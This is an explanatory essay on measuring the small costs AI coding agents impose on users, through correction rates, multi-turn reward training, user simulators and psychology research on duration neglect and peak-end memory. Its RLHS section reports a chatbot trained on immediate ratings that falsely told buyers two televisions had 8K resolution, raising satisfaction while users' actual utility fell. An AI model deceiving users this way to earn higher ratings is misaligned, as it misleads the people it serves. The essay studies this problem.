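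Some interruptions may save time. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interruptions came right after the agent presented a finished plan, an action that makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. These users stopped the agent before it had changed any code. An agent that skipped the plan might avoid the interruption but cause more rework later.

Sohail and colleagues read 20 Copilot pull requests and classified 36 requests from developers. Eight added requirements missing from the original task, and another eight suggested a different or simpler solution. Twelve pointed out a misunderstanding, an unfinished task or a fault. Across the full dataset, developers merged 78% of the pull requests where they had asked for changes and 62% of those where they hadn't. Perhaps they mostly correct work that is worth saving. Whatever the reason, a company that treated every request as a failure would penalise the agent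 for many pull requests that developers merged.

The company also has to decide what to divide the corrections by. Suppose one agent finishes a task in 20 turns with four corrections, and another finishes it in five turns with two. The first agent's pushback rate is 20% and the second's is 40%, so the first looks better, although its user wrote four times as many messages and made twice as many corrections. Corrections per finished task would favour the second agent, but the company would then need a way to tell when a task is finished. A user who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up.

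## The case for judging a response by what happens later

Suppose a user has just asked the coding agent for a download button. The agent can guess that the file should include cancelled orders, or it can ask. The guess earned +2 from a pleased user but led to the −5 six turns later, for a total of −3. If asking earns −0.5 and the correct file then earns +2, the total is +1.5, so a developer who compares totals would train the agent to ask. Judging by later results also favors the clear explanation that drew the −5. The user had already lost the half hour when the agent wrote it, so the fair comparison is with a vaguer explanation, which would have wasted even more of the user's time.

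The value of a response is then the average result of the sessions that follow from it. Researchers call this a Q-value:

Q(s, y) = expected score of the whole session if the assistant writes y at point s and then continues as usual

A real user can't go through the same session twice, so most methods generate the later turns with a user simulator.

### Two continuations from the same point

Gao and colleagues built this comparison into a training method called REFUEL. The assistant talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn and writes two different replies there. Both conversations then continue separately to the end, and a reward model scores each as a whole. Everything before the two replies is identical, so the difference between the scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference between the replies' Q-values. Training adjusts the assistant until, as nearly as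 possible,

(1/η) × [ln(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) − ln(π_new(y′) / π_old(y′))] = r − r′

Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities of a reply before and after the update, r and r′ are the scores of the two conversations, and η controls the size of each update. Suppose η is 0.5 and the conversation that began with a question scores 1.4 higher than the one that began with a guess. The update is meant to multiply the odds of asking, relative to guessing, by exp(0.7), or about two. The updated assistant holds new conversations for the next round, so it learns from situations that its own replies lead to.

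Gao and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, with a larger Llama model simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with those of the untrained model in 500 five-turn conversations. The table shows how often the trained model won. The other two methods use the same kind of update but train only the last reply.

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
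|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply, in existing conversations | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Last reply, in the assistant's own conversations | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Training on existing conversations gave the best opening reply, but its advantage over the untrained model had disappeared by turn 5. About half of REFUEL's average gain over this method came from training on the assistant's own conversations. Judging each response by what happened later added another 2.4 points on average but only 0.8 at turn 5, and with 500 conversations that 0.8 could easily be chance.

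The final score came from an ordinary reward model and did not deduct anything for the user's time. REFUEL offers a way to judge an earlier reply by a later result, but the developer still has to decide what counts as a good result.

### Feedback after the consequences

People who rate advice before acting on it have to predict how things will turn out, and the advice itself shapes that prediction. A chatbot can therefore raise an immediate rating by making the user too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing users a simulated outcome before asking for the rating. The simulation doesn't take the chatbot's claims into account, so even if it is inaccurate, the chatbot can't raise the rating by distorting what the user believes.

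They tested this with chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot has the price and features of three products, while a simulated user knows only what the product must have, such as 8K resolution in a television. The user questions the chatbot and buys one of the products or none. The simulation then reveals whether the purchase has the required feature before an AI judge chooses the better of this service and an alternative. The researchers trained one chatbot on these choices and another on choices the judge made before seeing the outcome.

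They also measured each purchase's actual utility to the user. A product without the required feature scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a user who pays $500 when a suitable television costs $400 scores 0.8. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

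In one study, 200 people each used one of the two chatbots and rated the service twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

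The two chatbots' ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so a survey at the end of the chat would have missed a large difference in how well they served their users.

The consequence in this study was a single fact that the simulation could look up. For the download button, the simulation would have to predict that the accountant's totals won't match, perhaps weeks later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences need a more adaptive simulation. Hindsight also mainly corrects wrong expectations. A user who has read forty unnecessary recaps was never deceived about them, so a judge could account for the reading time only if the simulated outcome included it.

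### Rewarding success and charging for length

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, include a charge for the user's effort in the score of a conversation:

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success is measured by comparing the result with a reference solution or running tests on it. The token penalty is λ for each token the user reads or writes. An AI judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1. According to Evaluating Evals' *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, the judge gives higher scores for behaviour such as asking clarifying questions and guiding the user through the work.

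To score a reply, Wu and colleagues have a language model play the user for the next few turns, repeat this several times, and average R over the continuations. Training then favours the replies with higher averages. They tried looking one, two and three turns ahead, and looking further generally helped.

The formula caps the penalty for length at 1, which limits its effect on long sessions. If λ were 0.0002, a conversation of 2,000 tokens would receive a penalty of 0.4. The penalty would reach the cap at 5,000 tokens, so a session of 50,000 tokens would be penalized no more than one of 5,000. If asking many questions raised the interactivity score from 0.5 to 0.9, that would cancel the penalty for 2,000 tokens. Below the cap, each token also adds the same penalty whether the user skims it in a report or has to think hard before typing it.

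In simulated conversations, a small model trained this way scored 18.5% better on the tasks than the best comparison model and used 13.3% fewer tokens. The coding gain was small in absolute terms, from 11% to 13% of tests passed.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, write documents with an anonymous assistant. With CollabLLM, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and users spent 10.4% less time, which would be about three minutes on a half-hour document. Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, a summary of the research, reports that the assistant also beat the original model when that model was instructed to ask questions and take the initiative. Document ratings were 0.12 higher than with the best alternative, and interaction ratings were 0.14 higher.

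This is better evidence of the burden on users than a longer conversation or a higher score from an AI judge, because it measures people's time. But the participants were paid to write short-lived documents, and none of them had to supervise an agent or work with its code later.

### The price of a question

A question can also save time in later sessions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, study an assistant that books travel, shops and arranges meetings for the same person over many tasks. They value a question by

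V = (sum of expected gains in later tasks) − (cost of asking)

In their example, asking which aeroplane seat the user prefers carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each later booking by 0.05. An assistant that considers only the current booking never asks, although the total benefit equals the penalty after three later bookings and exceeds it by 0.05 after four.

The researchers tested several policies on 180 synthetic users with ten tasks each. The penalty for asking included the user's effort and, weighted separately, the risk of disclosing personal information.

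| Policy | Questions per user | Benefit in tasks | Benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask if it pays off in the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Ask if it pays off over later tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |

Without its cost term, the policy that considers later tasks asked 1.79 times as many questions. The benefit in tasks rose by only 0.07, while the benefit after costs fell by 0.26. Cursor's Composer had a related problem because its reward didn't penalize questions.

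The advantage of considering later tasks was small over ten tasks and could be due to chance, but it was larger over twenty. The ranking also depends on weights that the researchers chose. If effort counted about 2.4 times as heavily as they assumed, the policy would do worse than asking nothing, even if it asked the same questions. No real user in the experiment said how much avoiding a question was worth to them.

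Users would not have to repeat their answers if the assistant remembered them. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) measures effort as the number of times a simulated user has to enforce a preference, such as a wish for short explanations. An assistant that took notes after each session needed fewer reminders in later sessions, and a study with 19 people also favoured assistants with memory. The simulation probably exaggerates the harm, because its users refuse to take any information from a reply that breaks a preference, while real people may use it anyway.

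*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal agents remember how their users want them to behave. Its benchmark covers 14 preferences, including how much the agent explains and when it acts without asking. Four simulated users, based on television characters, each went through 99 sessions representing four months and revealed their preferences by how they reacted to the agent. Without memory, four language models chose the right behaviour in 49.6% of cases, close to the 45.2% expected by chance. Keeping notes in a file raised this to 59.2%. Three systems that search past sessions stayed at about 50%, mostly because they retrieved what the agent had worked on rather than how the user had reacted.

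Models sometimes failed to follow even a stated preference. For five of the settings, including short replies and hidden reasoning, only 60% of replies complied after the model had received the preference and selected the right setting. The notes also led agents to apply preferences too widely. When a user wanted different behaviour at work and in private life, agents with a notes file were less likely than agents without memory to get both contexts right.

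### Corrections from simulated programmers

For coding agents, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, many of them from SWE-chat. A new agent receives the original code and the user's opening request. After each turn, a simulator reads a summary of what the agent did and either stays silent or sends a message based on what the original user wanted. The researchers score the finished code and, separately, the amount of correction:

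User Correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × hints that something may be wrong

They tested seven models that were current in mid-2026, twice on each task.

| Model | Success rate | User Correction per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 | 38.8 |
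| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 | 36.2 |

Models that succeeded more often needed less correction, with a correlation of −0.92. But a model that needs fewer corrections can also take longer. Opus 4.8 needed 0.21 fewer corrections per task than GPT-5.5 but took 12.6 minutes longer. Apart from its higher success rate, Opus 4.8 would benefit a user who had to wait only if avoiding one correction was worth at least an hour of waiting. The comparison would be completely different for someone who does other work while the model runs. Server location may also account for part of the difference in times.

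The simulator can't interrupt an agent mid-turn, edit a file or look at the screen, so it can't reproduce some of the ways real users save time, such as stopping an agent as soon as it goes wrong or fixing a line by hand. *SWE-Together* also works best when the original user had clear goals and the result can be checked, so it gives little information about open-ended work.

### Users with no time to lose

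A simulated user can answer the fortieth question as readily as the first, and it can read a 2,000-word report without losing time it needs for something else. An assistant trained with such a user learns to save time only if the developer includes a penalty for time in the score, or if the simulator reproduces what people do when they lose patience.

Developers can script some impatience into simulated users. Those in Li and colleagues' benchmark keep notes such as "it tends to over-explain", and may react more sharply the third time a mistake occurs than the first. But the script reflects someone's guess about when people get irritated. Another option is to learn from real conversations, because people can show impatience by replying briefly or leaving early.

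*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares user simulators by how real people respond to the assistants trained with them. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages to ChatGPT. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant trained with the first simulator to the original assistant in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the second in 58%.

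Giving the role-playing simulator different personalities, including an impatient one, helped in automated tests but did not close the gap. Using a larger model for the simulator brought no clear gain. But CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and its participants saved time, so role-play can work for at least some tasks and rewards. Suh and colleagues limited training conversations to five turns and found no significant difference on a benchmark's coding tasks between assistants trained with the two simulators. Their result therefore supports using real data but doesn't show that the simulator can reproduce fatigue in a long coding session.

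Checking whether simulated users seem real is a weaker test, because a simulator can write convincing messages and still fail to react when an agent behaves differently from the one in the recording. When four people compared recordings of real users with *SWE-Together*'s simulated ones, they mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

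Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested this on 89 recorded sessions. They identified actions that the original user had objected to, then told one agent to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. A good simulator should give the considerate agent an easier session. Each replay received the score

score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

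with the opening request left out of both counts. For example, if an agent meets 90% of the goals but needs eight messages where the real user sent five, it scores 0.9 × 6/9 = 0.6.

With SWE-Together's simulator, the considerate agent won 55.6% of comparisons, which could be due to chance. In 96% of the replays, this simulator failed at least once to step in where the real user had. It could send only the recorded user's messages, and often none of them fit. SWE-WhatIf's own simulator works instead from a list of what the user wanted and why. With it, the considerate agent won 66.3% of comparisons, a clear improvement, though the inconsiderate agent still did better on 23 of the 89 tasks.

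The simulator's messages also became less like the real user's when it built on its own earlier replies. An AI judge rated their similarity at 53 out of 100 for single replies and 45 for three in a row. A session of forty turns would give the simulator many more chances to diverge from the real user.

Kim and colleagues also replayed the sessions of 16 people who use coding agents, with three different agents each. Participants marked 49% of the simulated user's messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Three found that the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have let go. The replays were still useful, since 14 participants changed their ranking of the agents after reading them. But each replay lasted at most three turns, which gave a user little time to lose patience.

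Kim and colleagues acknowledge two assumptions that matter especially for small burdens on the user. Their simulated user reads everything the agent does, although real people may read quickly or skip parts. It also ignores anything the recording gives it no reason to react to. If a new agent writes reports twice as long as the old one's, and the original user never mentioned length, the simulated user won't complain, and a comparison of the two agents would miss the extra reading.

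### Testing simulators on fatigue

A developer could begin by checking a simulator for long sessions against a burden whose effect on people is already known. In Anthropic's test, for example, people were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session, so the simulator should show a similar decline on the same task. If it refuses equally often at the second request and the sixtieth, it will make an agent with many approval requests look safer than it is.

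For other burdens, the developer could randomly assign real users to an agent that opens every reply with a recap or to the same agent without recaps, then run simulated users through both versions. The comparison should cover reading time, missed errors and how many people give up, both early and late in the session. SWE-WhatIf's test with the two agents is similar, but it uses only actions that someone objected to. Adding a known burden would also test the simulator on burdens that people tolerate without objecting. The time measurements could replace the penalties that researchers now choose for questions and text.

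A simulator that passed these tests could still be a poor training partner, because an assistant may learn to exploit whatever errors remain. Suh and colleagues' design addresses this by training assistants that differ only in their simulator and giving them to people. For user costs, the participants would need to do their own work in long sessions, and the trial would have to measure their time as well as their preferences. If the standard deviation of session times is as large as their average, the number of independent sessions needed to detect a 10% difference is roughly

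n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.10² ≈ 1,600

for each assistant. CollabLLM's study could manage with 201 people only if their times varied much less, which is plausible when everyone has a similar document to write but unlikely when programmers bring their own projects.

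## Do people remember many small costs? Experiments on pain, effort and daily life

A rating at the end of a session can reflect forty small burdens only if the user's memory of the session reflects them. Psychologists have used films, cold water, medical procedures and mental arithmetic to test how people judge long experiences. In most of these experiments, people reported how they felt from moment to moment and later judged the experience as a whole, so the researchers could compare the two.

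Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, contrasted two ways people might form that judgement. If they add up the moments, every extra unpleasant minute makes the whole seem worse. If they average the moments, or perhaps only a few of them, an extra minute that is unpleasant but milder than the rest can make the whole seem better.

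### Film clips

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students twelve test clips without a plot. Six were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were distressing, such as an amputation. Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long, and each student saw half the clips at each length. The students moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt while watching. After each clip they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

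The distressing clips lasted 29 seconds on average in the short version and 84 seconds in the long one, but overall discomfort rose only from 55 to 65. This increase seems to have come from the students feeling worse as the clips went on. Once the researchers accounted for the most intense and the final slider readings, the correlation between length and overall discomfort was −0.02. The pleasant clips were rated 50 in the short version and 53 in the long one, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of them, a puppy and some waves, got lower ratings in the long version, although the students' feelings stayed positive almost to the end.

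Another 20 people watched the long versions of the distressing clips. In 72% of cases they reported that their reaction had got worse during the clip, while in 83% they reported that the content had stayed the same. Similarly, if a tenth permission request irritates a user more than the first, the stronger irritation can affect a later rating even if the user has no idea how many requests there were.

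In a second study, 96 people ranked the clips at the end of the session. People who knew about the ranking in advance gave length a little weight, with a correlation of 0.24 for the distressing clips, compared with 0.12 for people who had to rank from memory.

Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the average slider reading for each clip, but found that it added no predictive power beyond the peak and the end. Their clips were fairly uniform, so all three measures were probably similar. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people remember the peak and the end rather than the average, though it is good evidence that length has little effect of its own.

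### Cold water

In the best-known experiment, from *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more as the water warmed by about one degree. Most found the extra 30 seconds less unpleasant, but still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

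Twenty-two of the 32 chose the longer trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose it, compared with five of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the moment-by-moment reports, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, so the reporting had not caused the effect.

Seventeen of the students correctly identified the longer trial, nine reported no difference and six picked the wrong one. But their choices correlated only weakly with these answers (0.16) and strongly with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable overall (0.80). Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people had the information about length but did not pay attention to it when they chose.

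Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, pointed out that the choice alone doesn't prove this. Suppose one painful episode has moments of 2, 5 and 8, and another has 2, 5, 8 and 4. Someone might add up all the moments and then add the last change, because it matters to them whether things were getting better or worse:

First episode: 2 + 5 + 8 + (8 − 5) = 18

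Second episode: 2 + 5 + 8 + 4 + (4 − 8) = 15

This person counts every moment and still prefers the longer episode. Kahneman accepted the point in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000). The cold-water experiment shows that people don't simply add up their discomfort. To find out whether people ignore length, researchers have to vary the length and see whether the ratings change.

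### Colonoscopies

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) asked 154 patients to report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible instrument. The researchers did not set the length of the procedures, which ranged from 4 to 67 minutes. Length did not correlate significantly with how much total pain the patients remembered. A month later, 89 of the patients made a hypothetical choice between another colonoscopy and a stomach X-ray. According to the joint comment, the correlation between this choice and the length of the procedure was 0.01.

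Ariely and Loewenstein were not convinced, because most of the patients had received drugs, some of which can distort the sense of time. Kahneman replied that the patients had reported their pain every minute, which must have reminded them that time was passing. The doctors, who had taken no drugs, also ignored length when they judged how much pain their patients had felt.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports the randomised trial of prolonged procedures that Armitage discussed. The trial had 682 patients, and the longer procedure added up to three minutes with the instrument at rest. The extra time lowered pain in the final minutes from 2.5 to 1.7 out of 10, and remembered discomfort from 4.9 to 4.4.

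The trial is weaker evidence about the effect of a procedure's length and about whether a gentler ending makes patients more likely to return. The extended procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average, so comparing the groups tests the effect of the ending more than the effect of length. Over about five years, 53% of the patients with the gentler ending came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors had found.

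The trial also recorded pain throughout the procedure. Average pain was the best predictor of remembered discomfort, with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for peak pain and 0.33 for pain in the final three minutes. The length of the procedure had a correlation of 0.10, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation in the discomfort patients remembered.

### Mental arithmetic for five to nine minutes

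Watching a film or lying on an examination table takes little mental work. Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), in *Mental effort and discomfort*, studied a task that takes more effort and so is closer to checking an agent's work. Their 401 participants, recruited at a Canadian university, saw a new number every five seconds and typed the sum of the last two. The researchers randomly assigned each participant five to nine blocks of 15 sums, and each block took a little over a minute. One block was hard, one was easy and the rest, including the first and last, were of medium difficulty.

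After each block, participants rated their current effort and discomfort from 1 to 7. A few minutes after the task, they rated the "total amount" of each. The table shows how strongly these later ratings correlated with different features of the experience, alongside the results of the colonoscopy trial.

| Feature of the experience | Remembered discomfort, colonoscopy | Remembered discomfort, arithmetic | Remembered effort, arithmetic |
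|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Peak | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| End | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Beginning | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

People who had done nine blocks remembered no more effort or discomfort than people who had done five. With 401 participants, the true correlation between length and remembered ratings is probably between −0.13 and 0.07. If people had rated in proportion to the sum of their moment-by-moment reports, the correlation would have been about 0.5 for discomfort and 0.65 for effort, based on the spread of those reports. A seven-point scale might have reduced these figures somewhat, since people already near the top had little room to go higher, but it is very unlikely to have reduced them to zero.

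The average alone explained about 74% of the variation in remembered discomfort, about as much as the peak and the end together (73%). Adding either to the other explained only a few more percentage points. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people base these judgements mainly on the peak and the end, with the average adding a little.

The length of the task made no difference to people's willingness to do another one either. Discomfort at the end reduced their willingness a little. Their willingness depended most on how well they thought they had done, whether or not they were right. The result of a coding session may have a similar influence. A user who ends up with a working download button may be happy to use the agent again, however much they had to read to get it.

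An earlier study by Finn, which Hsu and colleagues describe, is the equivalent of the cold-water experiment for mental work. People learned a short list of difficult Spanish words and a longer list with the same number of difficult words plus some easier ones at the end. They remembered the longer list as less difficult, thought it had taken less time, and preferred to repeat it.

The arithmetic task is a limited model of a coding session. It lasted at most about ten minutes, and the longest version was less than twice as long as the shortest. Each participant also did the task only once, so they had no other length to compare it with. A programmer who has used several agents can compare them, and may notice that one takes far longer than it should. Kahneman and colleagues suspected that length matters when an experience is much longer or shorter than people expect.

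### Peak and end, or the average

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from this research. The peak-end score had a correlation of 0.581 with people's later judgements (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), higher than the correlation for the beginning or the least intense moment. The effect of an experience's length was close to zero. But the plain average of all the moments predicted people's judgements about as well as the peak and the end did.

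Peaks and averages are hard to separate as predictors of memory because an experience with a terrible peak usually has a bad average too. In two studies of everyday well-being, people's peaks correlated with their averages at 0.79 to 0.84. A researcher who measures only peaks and ends will therefore find that they predict memory well, even if people remember the average.

A made-up example shows what the two rules have in common. In one session, the user has twenty moments, each with a discomfort of 2. In another, the user has ten moments, nine with a discomfort of 2 and one in the middle with a discomfort of 6.

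| Session | Total discomfort | Average of peak and end | Average of all moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty moments of 2 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Nine moments of 2, one of 6 | 24 | 4 | 2.4 |

The first session is much worse for the user in total, but a user whose memory follows the peak-end rule would remember it as much better than the second. A user who remembers the average of all the moments would also remember it as better, but by a smaller margin. Both users would remember the second session as improved if a developer removed its single bad moment, but neither would remember the first as improved if the developer cut it from twenty moments to ten.

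Averaging does let small costs count in another way. Suppose a user feels neutral for most of a session, has a discomfort of 2 for some minutes, and feels neutral at the end.

| Session | Total discomfort | Average of peak and end | Average of all moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes, 10 of them annoying | 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 40 minutes, 20 of them annoying | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 minutes, 20 of them annoying | 40 | 1 | 0.5 |

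Someone who remembers the average would rate the second session worse than the first, because annoyances fill a larger share of it. They would rate the third session the same as the first, although it contains twice as many annoying minutes, because an average reflects the share of annoying minutes and not their number. Under the peak-end rule, all three sessions seem equally good.

This difference affects what a session rating can detect. If people remember the average moment, their rating could fall when an agent adds a pointless recap to every reply and the session otherwise stays the same. It would not fall if the agent needed twice as many turns to do the same job and each turn was as tolerable as before. In the earlier example of a developer who scores each minute, cutting the routine work from forty minutes to ten raises the average over all minutes only from −0.98 to −0.92.

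### When people do take length into account

In some experiments, longer experiences did get worse ratings. Schreiber and Kahneman (2000) played people a series of unpleasant sounds and found that they judged longer sounds to be worse, even when the peak and the end were the same. As Ariely and Loewenstein explain, the effect was substantial but additive. If people added up their discomfort properly, ten more seconds of a very loud noise would worsen the rating more than ten more seconds of a mild one, because the total is intensity multiplied by time. Instead, the ratings behaved roughly like

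discomfort rating = a × intensity + b × length

where a and b are constants, so the extra ten seconds made the same difference in both cases. For mild annoyances this is good news. A memory of this kind would give twenty extra minutes of dull reading as much weight as twenty extra minutes of something much worse.

Schreiber and Kahneman thought that people paid attention to length because they heard many sounds of different lengths in a row. Other results fit this explanation. Rinot and Zakay found that length affected annoyance ratings more when participants also estimated how long each sound had lasted than when they rated only the annoyance. Morewedge and colleagues found that people are more sensitive to length in familiar experiences, such as a ringing telephone. In Ariely's experiments with painful heat and pressure, length affected ratings when the pain varied over time but not when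 it stayed constant. Ariely's result gives less reason to expect ratings to reflect how long routine costs go on, since these costs tend to be much the same from one turn to the next.

People may also leave out length because of how the question is worded. Ariely and Loewenstein argue that when a colleague asks how a trip to the Grand Canyon was, a useful answer describes a typical day. Calling the trip "wonderful" only because two weeks of fairly good days add up to a lot would mislead the colleague. People may interpret a researcher's question the same way. In Ariely and Loewenstein's experiments, participants gave more weight to length when the task made this interpretation less natural, for example when they had to make a decision instead of giving a rating.

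This can't be the whole explanation, because Redelmeier and colleagues asked for the "total discomfort" and Hsu and colleagues for the "total amount" of effort, and length still hardly mattered. On the other hand, the three researchers who wrote the joint comment all agree that people find it hard to know what "total pain" means on a rating scale. Claude Code's question, "How is Claude doing this session?", doesn't mention a total and sounds much more like the question about the Grand Canyon.

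Kahneman objected that Ariely and Loewenstein's experiments practically guaranteed an effect of length, because each participant judged experiences of several lengths and so was reminded of something people would otherwise overlook. In ordinary life, he argued, people usually judge one experience at a time and remember the judgement. Ariely and colleagues agree that people who can compare different lengths will take length into account, but disagree with him about how often people can make such comparisons in ordinary life. Someone who rates a single coding session is in the situation Kahneman describes, while someone who has just done the same task with two agents is closer to the participants in the experiments.

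Ariely and Loewenstein also doubted that ignoring length often leads people to bad decisions. They thought this would happen only if people don't know how long the next experience will last, can't decide when to end it, and are likely to have one about as long as the last. They considered it rare for all three to be true, but using a coding agent seems to come fairly close. An agent's tendencies carry over from one session to the next, and users rarely know in advance how many turns a task will take. They can stop at any time, but then they may have to finish the work themselves.

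### Days, holidays, songs and a virtual-reality film

The classic experiments used short, intense and fairly simple experiences, whereas a coding session is long, mild and varied. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the limits of the peak-end rule and suggests that it does worse in such conditions. Miron-Shatz (2009), for example, asked people in three national samples to go through a day episode by episode. Their average feeling, weighted by the length of each episode, best predicted how they judged the whole day. They largely ignored how the day had ended, and the peaks mattered mainly when people compared days. In a study of holidays lasting 2 to 16 days, the average over each 24 hours best predicted how happy people remembered being.

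These results suggest that long, unremarkable stretches do affect memory. They don't show that people add up small costs, because every day has about the same number of waking hours. When the length is fixed, the total is the average multiplied by a constant, so the two predict people's judgements equally well. The study of holidays did include different lengths, and people's memories followed the average rather than the total.

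In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) tested a more complicated experience, a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes in which forty students played an android. Two scientists greet the android happily, then one kills the other and turns on the android. The students retold the story, the researchers divided it into episodes, and the students rated how good or bad each episode had felt and how emotionally arousing it had been. Averages over all the episodes predicted the students' overall ratings, both immediately afterwards and a week later, better than the peak and the end did. But the students rated the episodes after the film, so the study compares one memory with another. Someone who dislikes the film as a whole may remember each episode as worse than it felt.

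Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014), in *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, avoided this problem by having 54 psychology students rate songs while they listened. The students' average rating had the most influence on how emotionally intense they later judged a song to be, but peaks and endings also contributed. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that people keep a running average in which some moments count more than others. This would also explain why length matters so little, since a listener can update a single number without remembering how many moments went into it.

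The largest study of daily life found a similar mixture. In Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2024), *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, 1,889 people reported how they felt four or five times a day for four weeks, then judged their well-being as a whole. Their 131,575 usable reports showed that peaks and endings influenced these judgements more than an equal weighting of all moments would predict. The size of this effect depended on the wording of the question and on how broadly the researchers defined a peak. The best or worst week had more influence than the best or worst single moment.

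Scharbert and colleagues asked everyone about roughly the same period, so their study can't show whether the length of the period matters. It suggests, though, that a run of mildly bad days can act as a peak. If memory for coding agents works similarly, a week in which an agent is slightly irritating every day could lower a user's opinion of it more than one bad session would. A survey about the past month might then detect small irritations that a survey about a single session misses.

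Memories also change with time. Strijbosch and colleagues mention a study of holidays in which the peak and the end predicted people's judgements one day and three weeks later, but not seven weeks later. Li and colleagues explain that people by then rely more on their general knowledge of such events than on remembered details. A user who decides after several months whether to keep paying for an agent may be relying on a general belief, such as "it's good but slow". That belief could reflect the time lost to many small delays if the user has noticed a pattern.

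In their own survey, Li and colleagues studied a mild burden of daily life, waiting to see a doctor. They questioned 324 outpatients at a hospital in Xinjiang, usually within minutes of the consultation. Waiting time was almost unrelated to patients' ratings of the visit or their trust in the doctor. This looks like duration neglect, but most of the questions concerned the doctor and the consultation, and patients may have left out the wait because it wasn't the doctor's fault.

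### An experiment on mild, repeated annoyances

None of these experiments varied the number of small annoyances independently of their intensity and the length of the whole experience. The three sessions of 40 and 80 minutes in the example above would make a suitable test. Researchers could randomly assign each person to one session without telling them about the others, give everyone the same work, and interrupt them with small requests, such as confirming a step that is obviously correct. If people remember the peak and the end, all three groups should give the same rating. If they remember the average, the group with the most frequent interruptions should give the worst rating, and the other two should give the same rating. If they add up the annoyances, both groups with twenty annoying minutes should give worse ratings than the group with ten.

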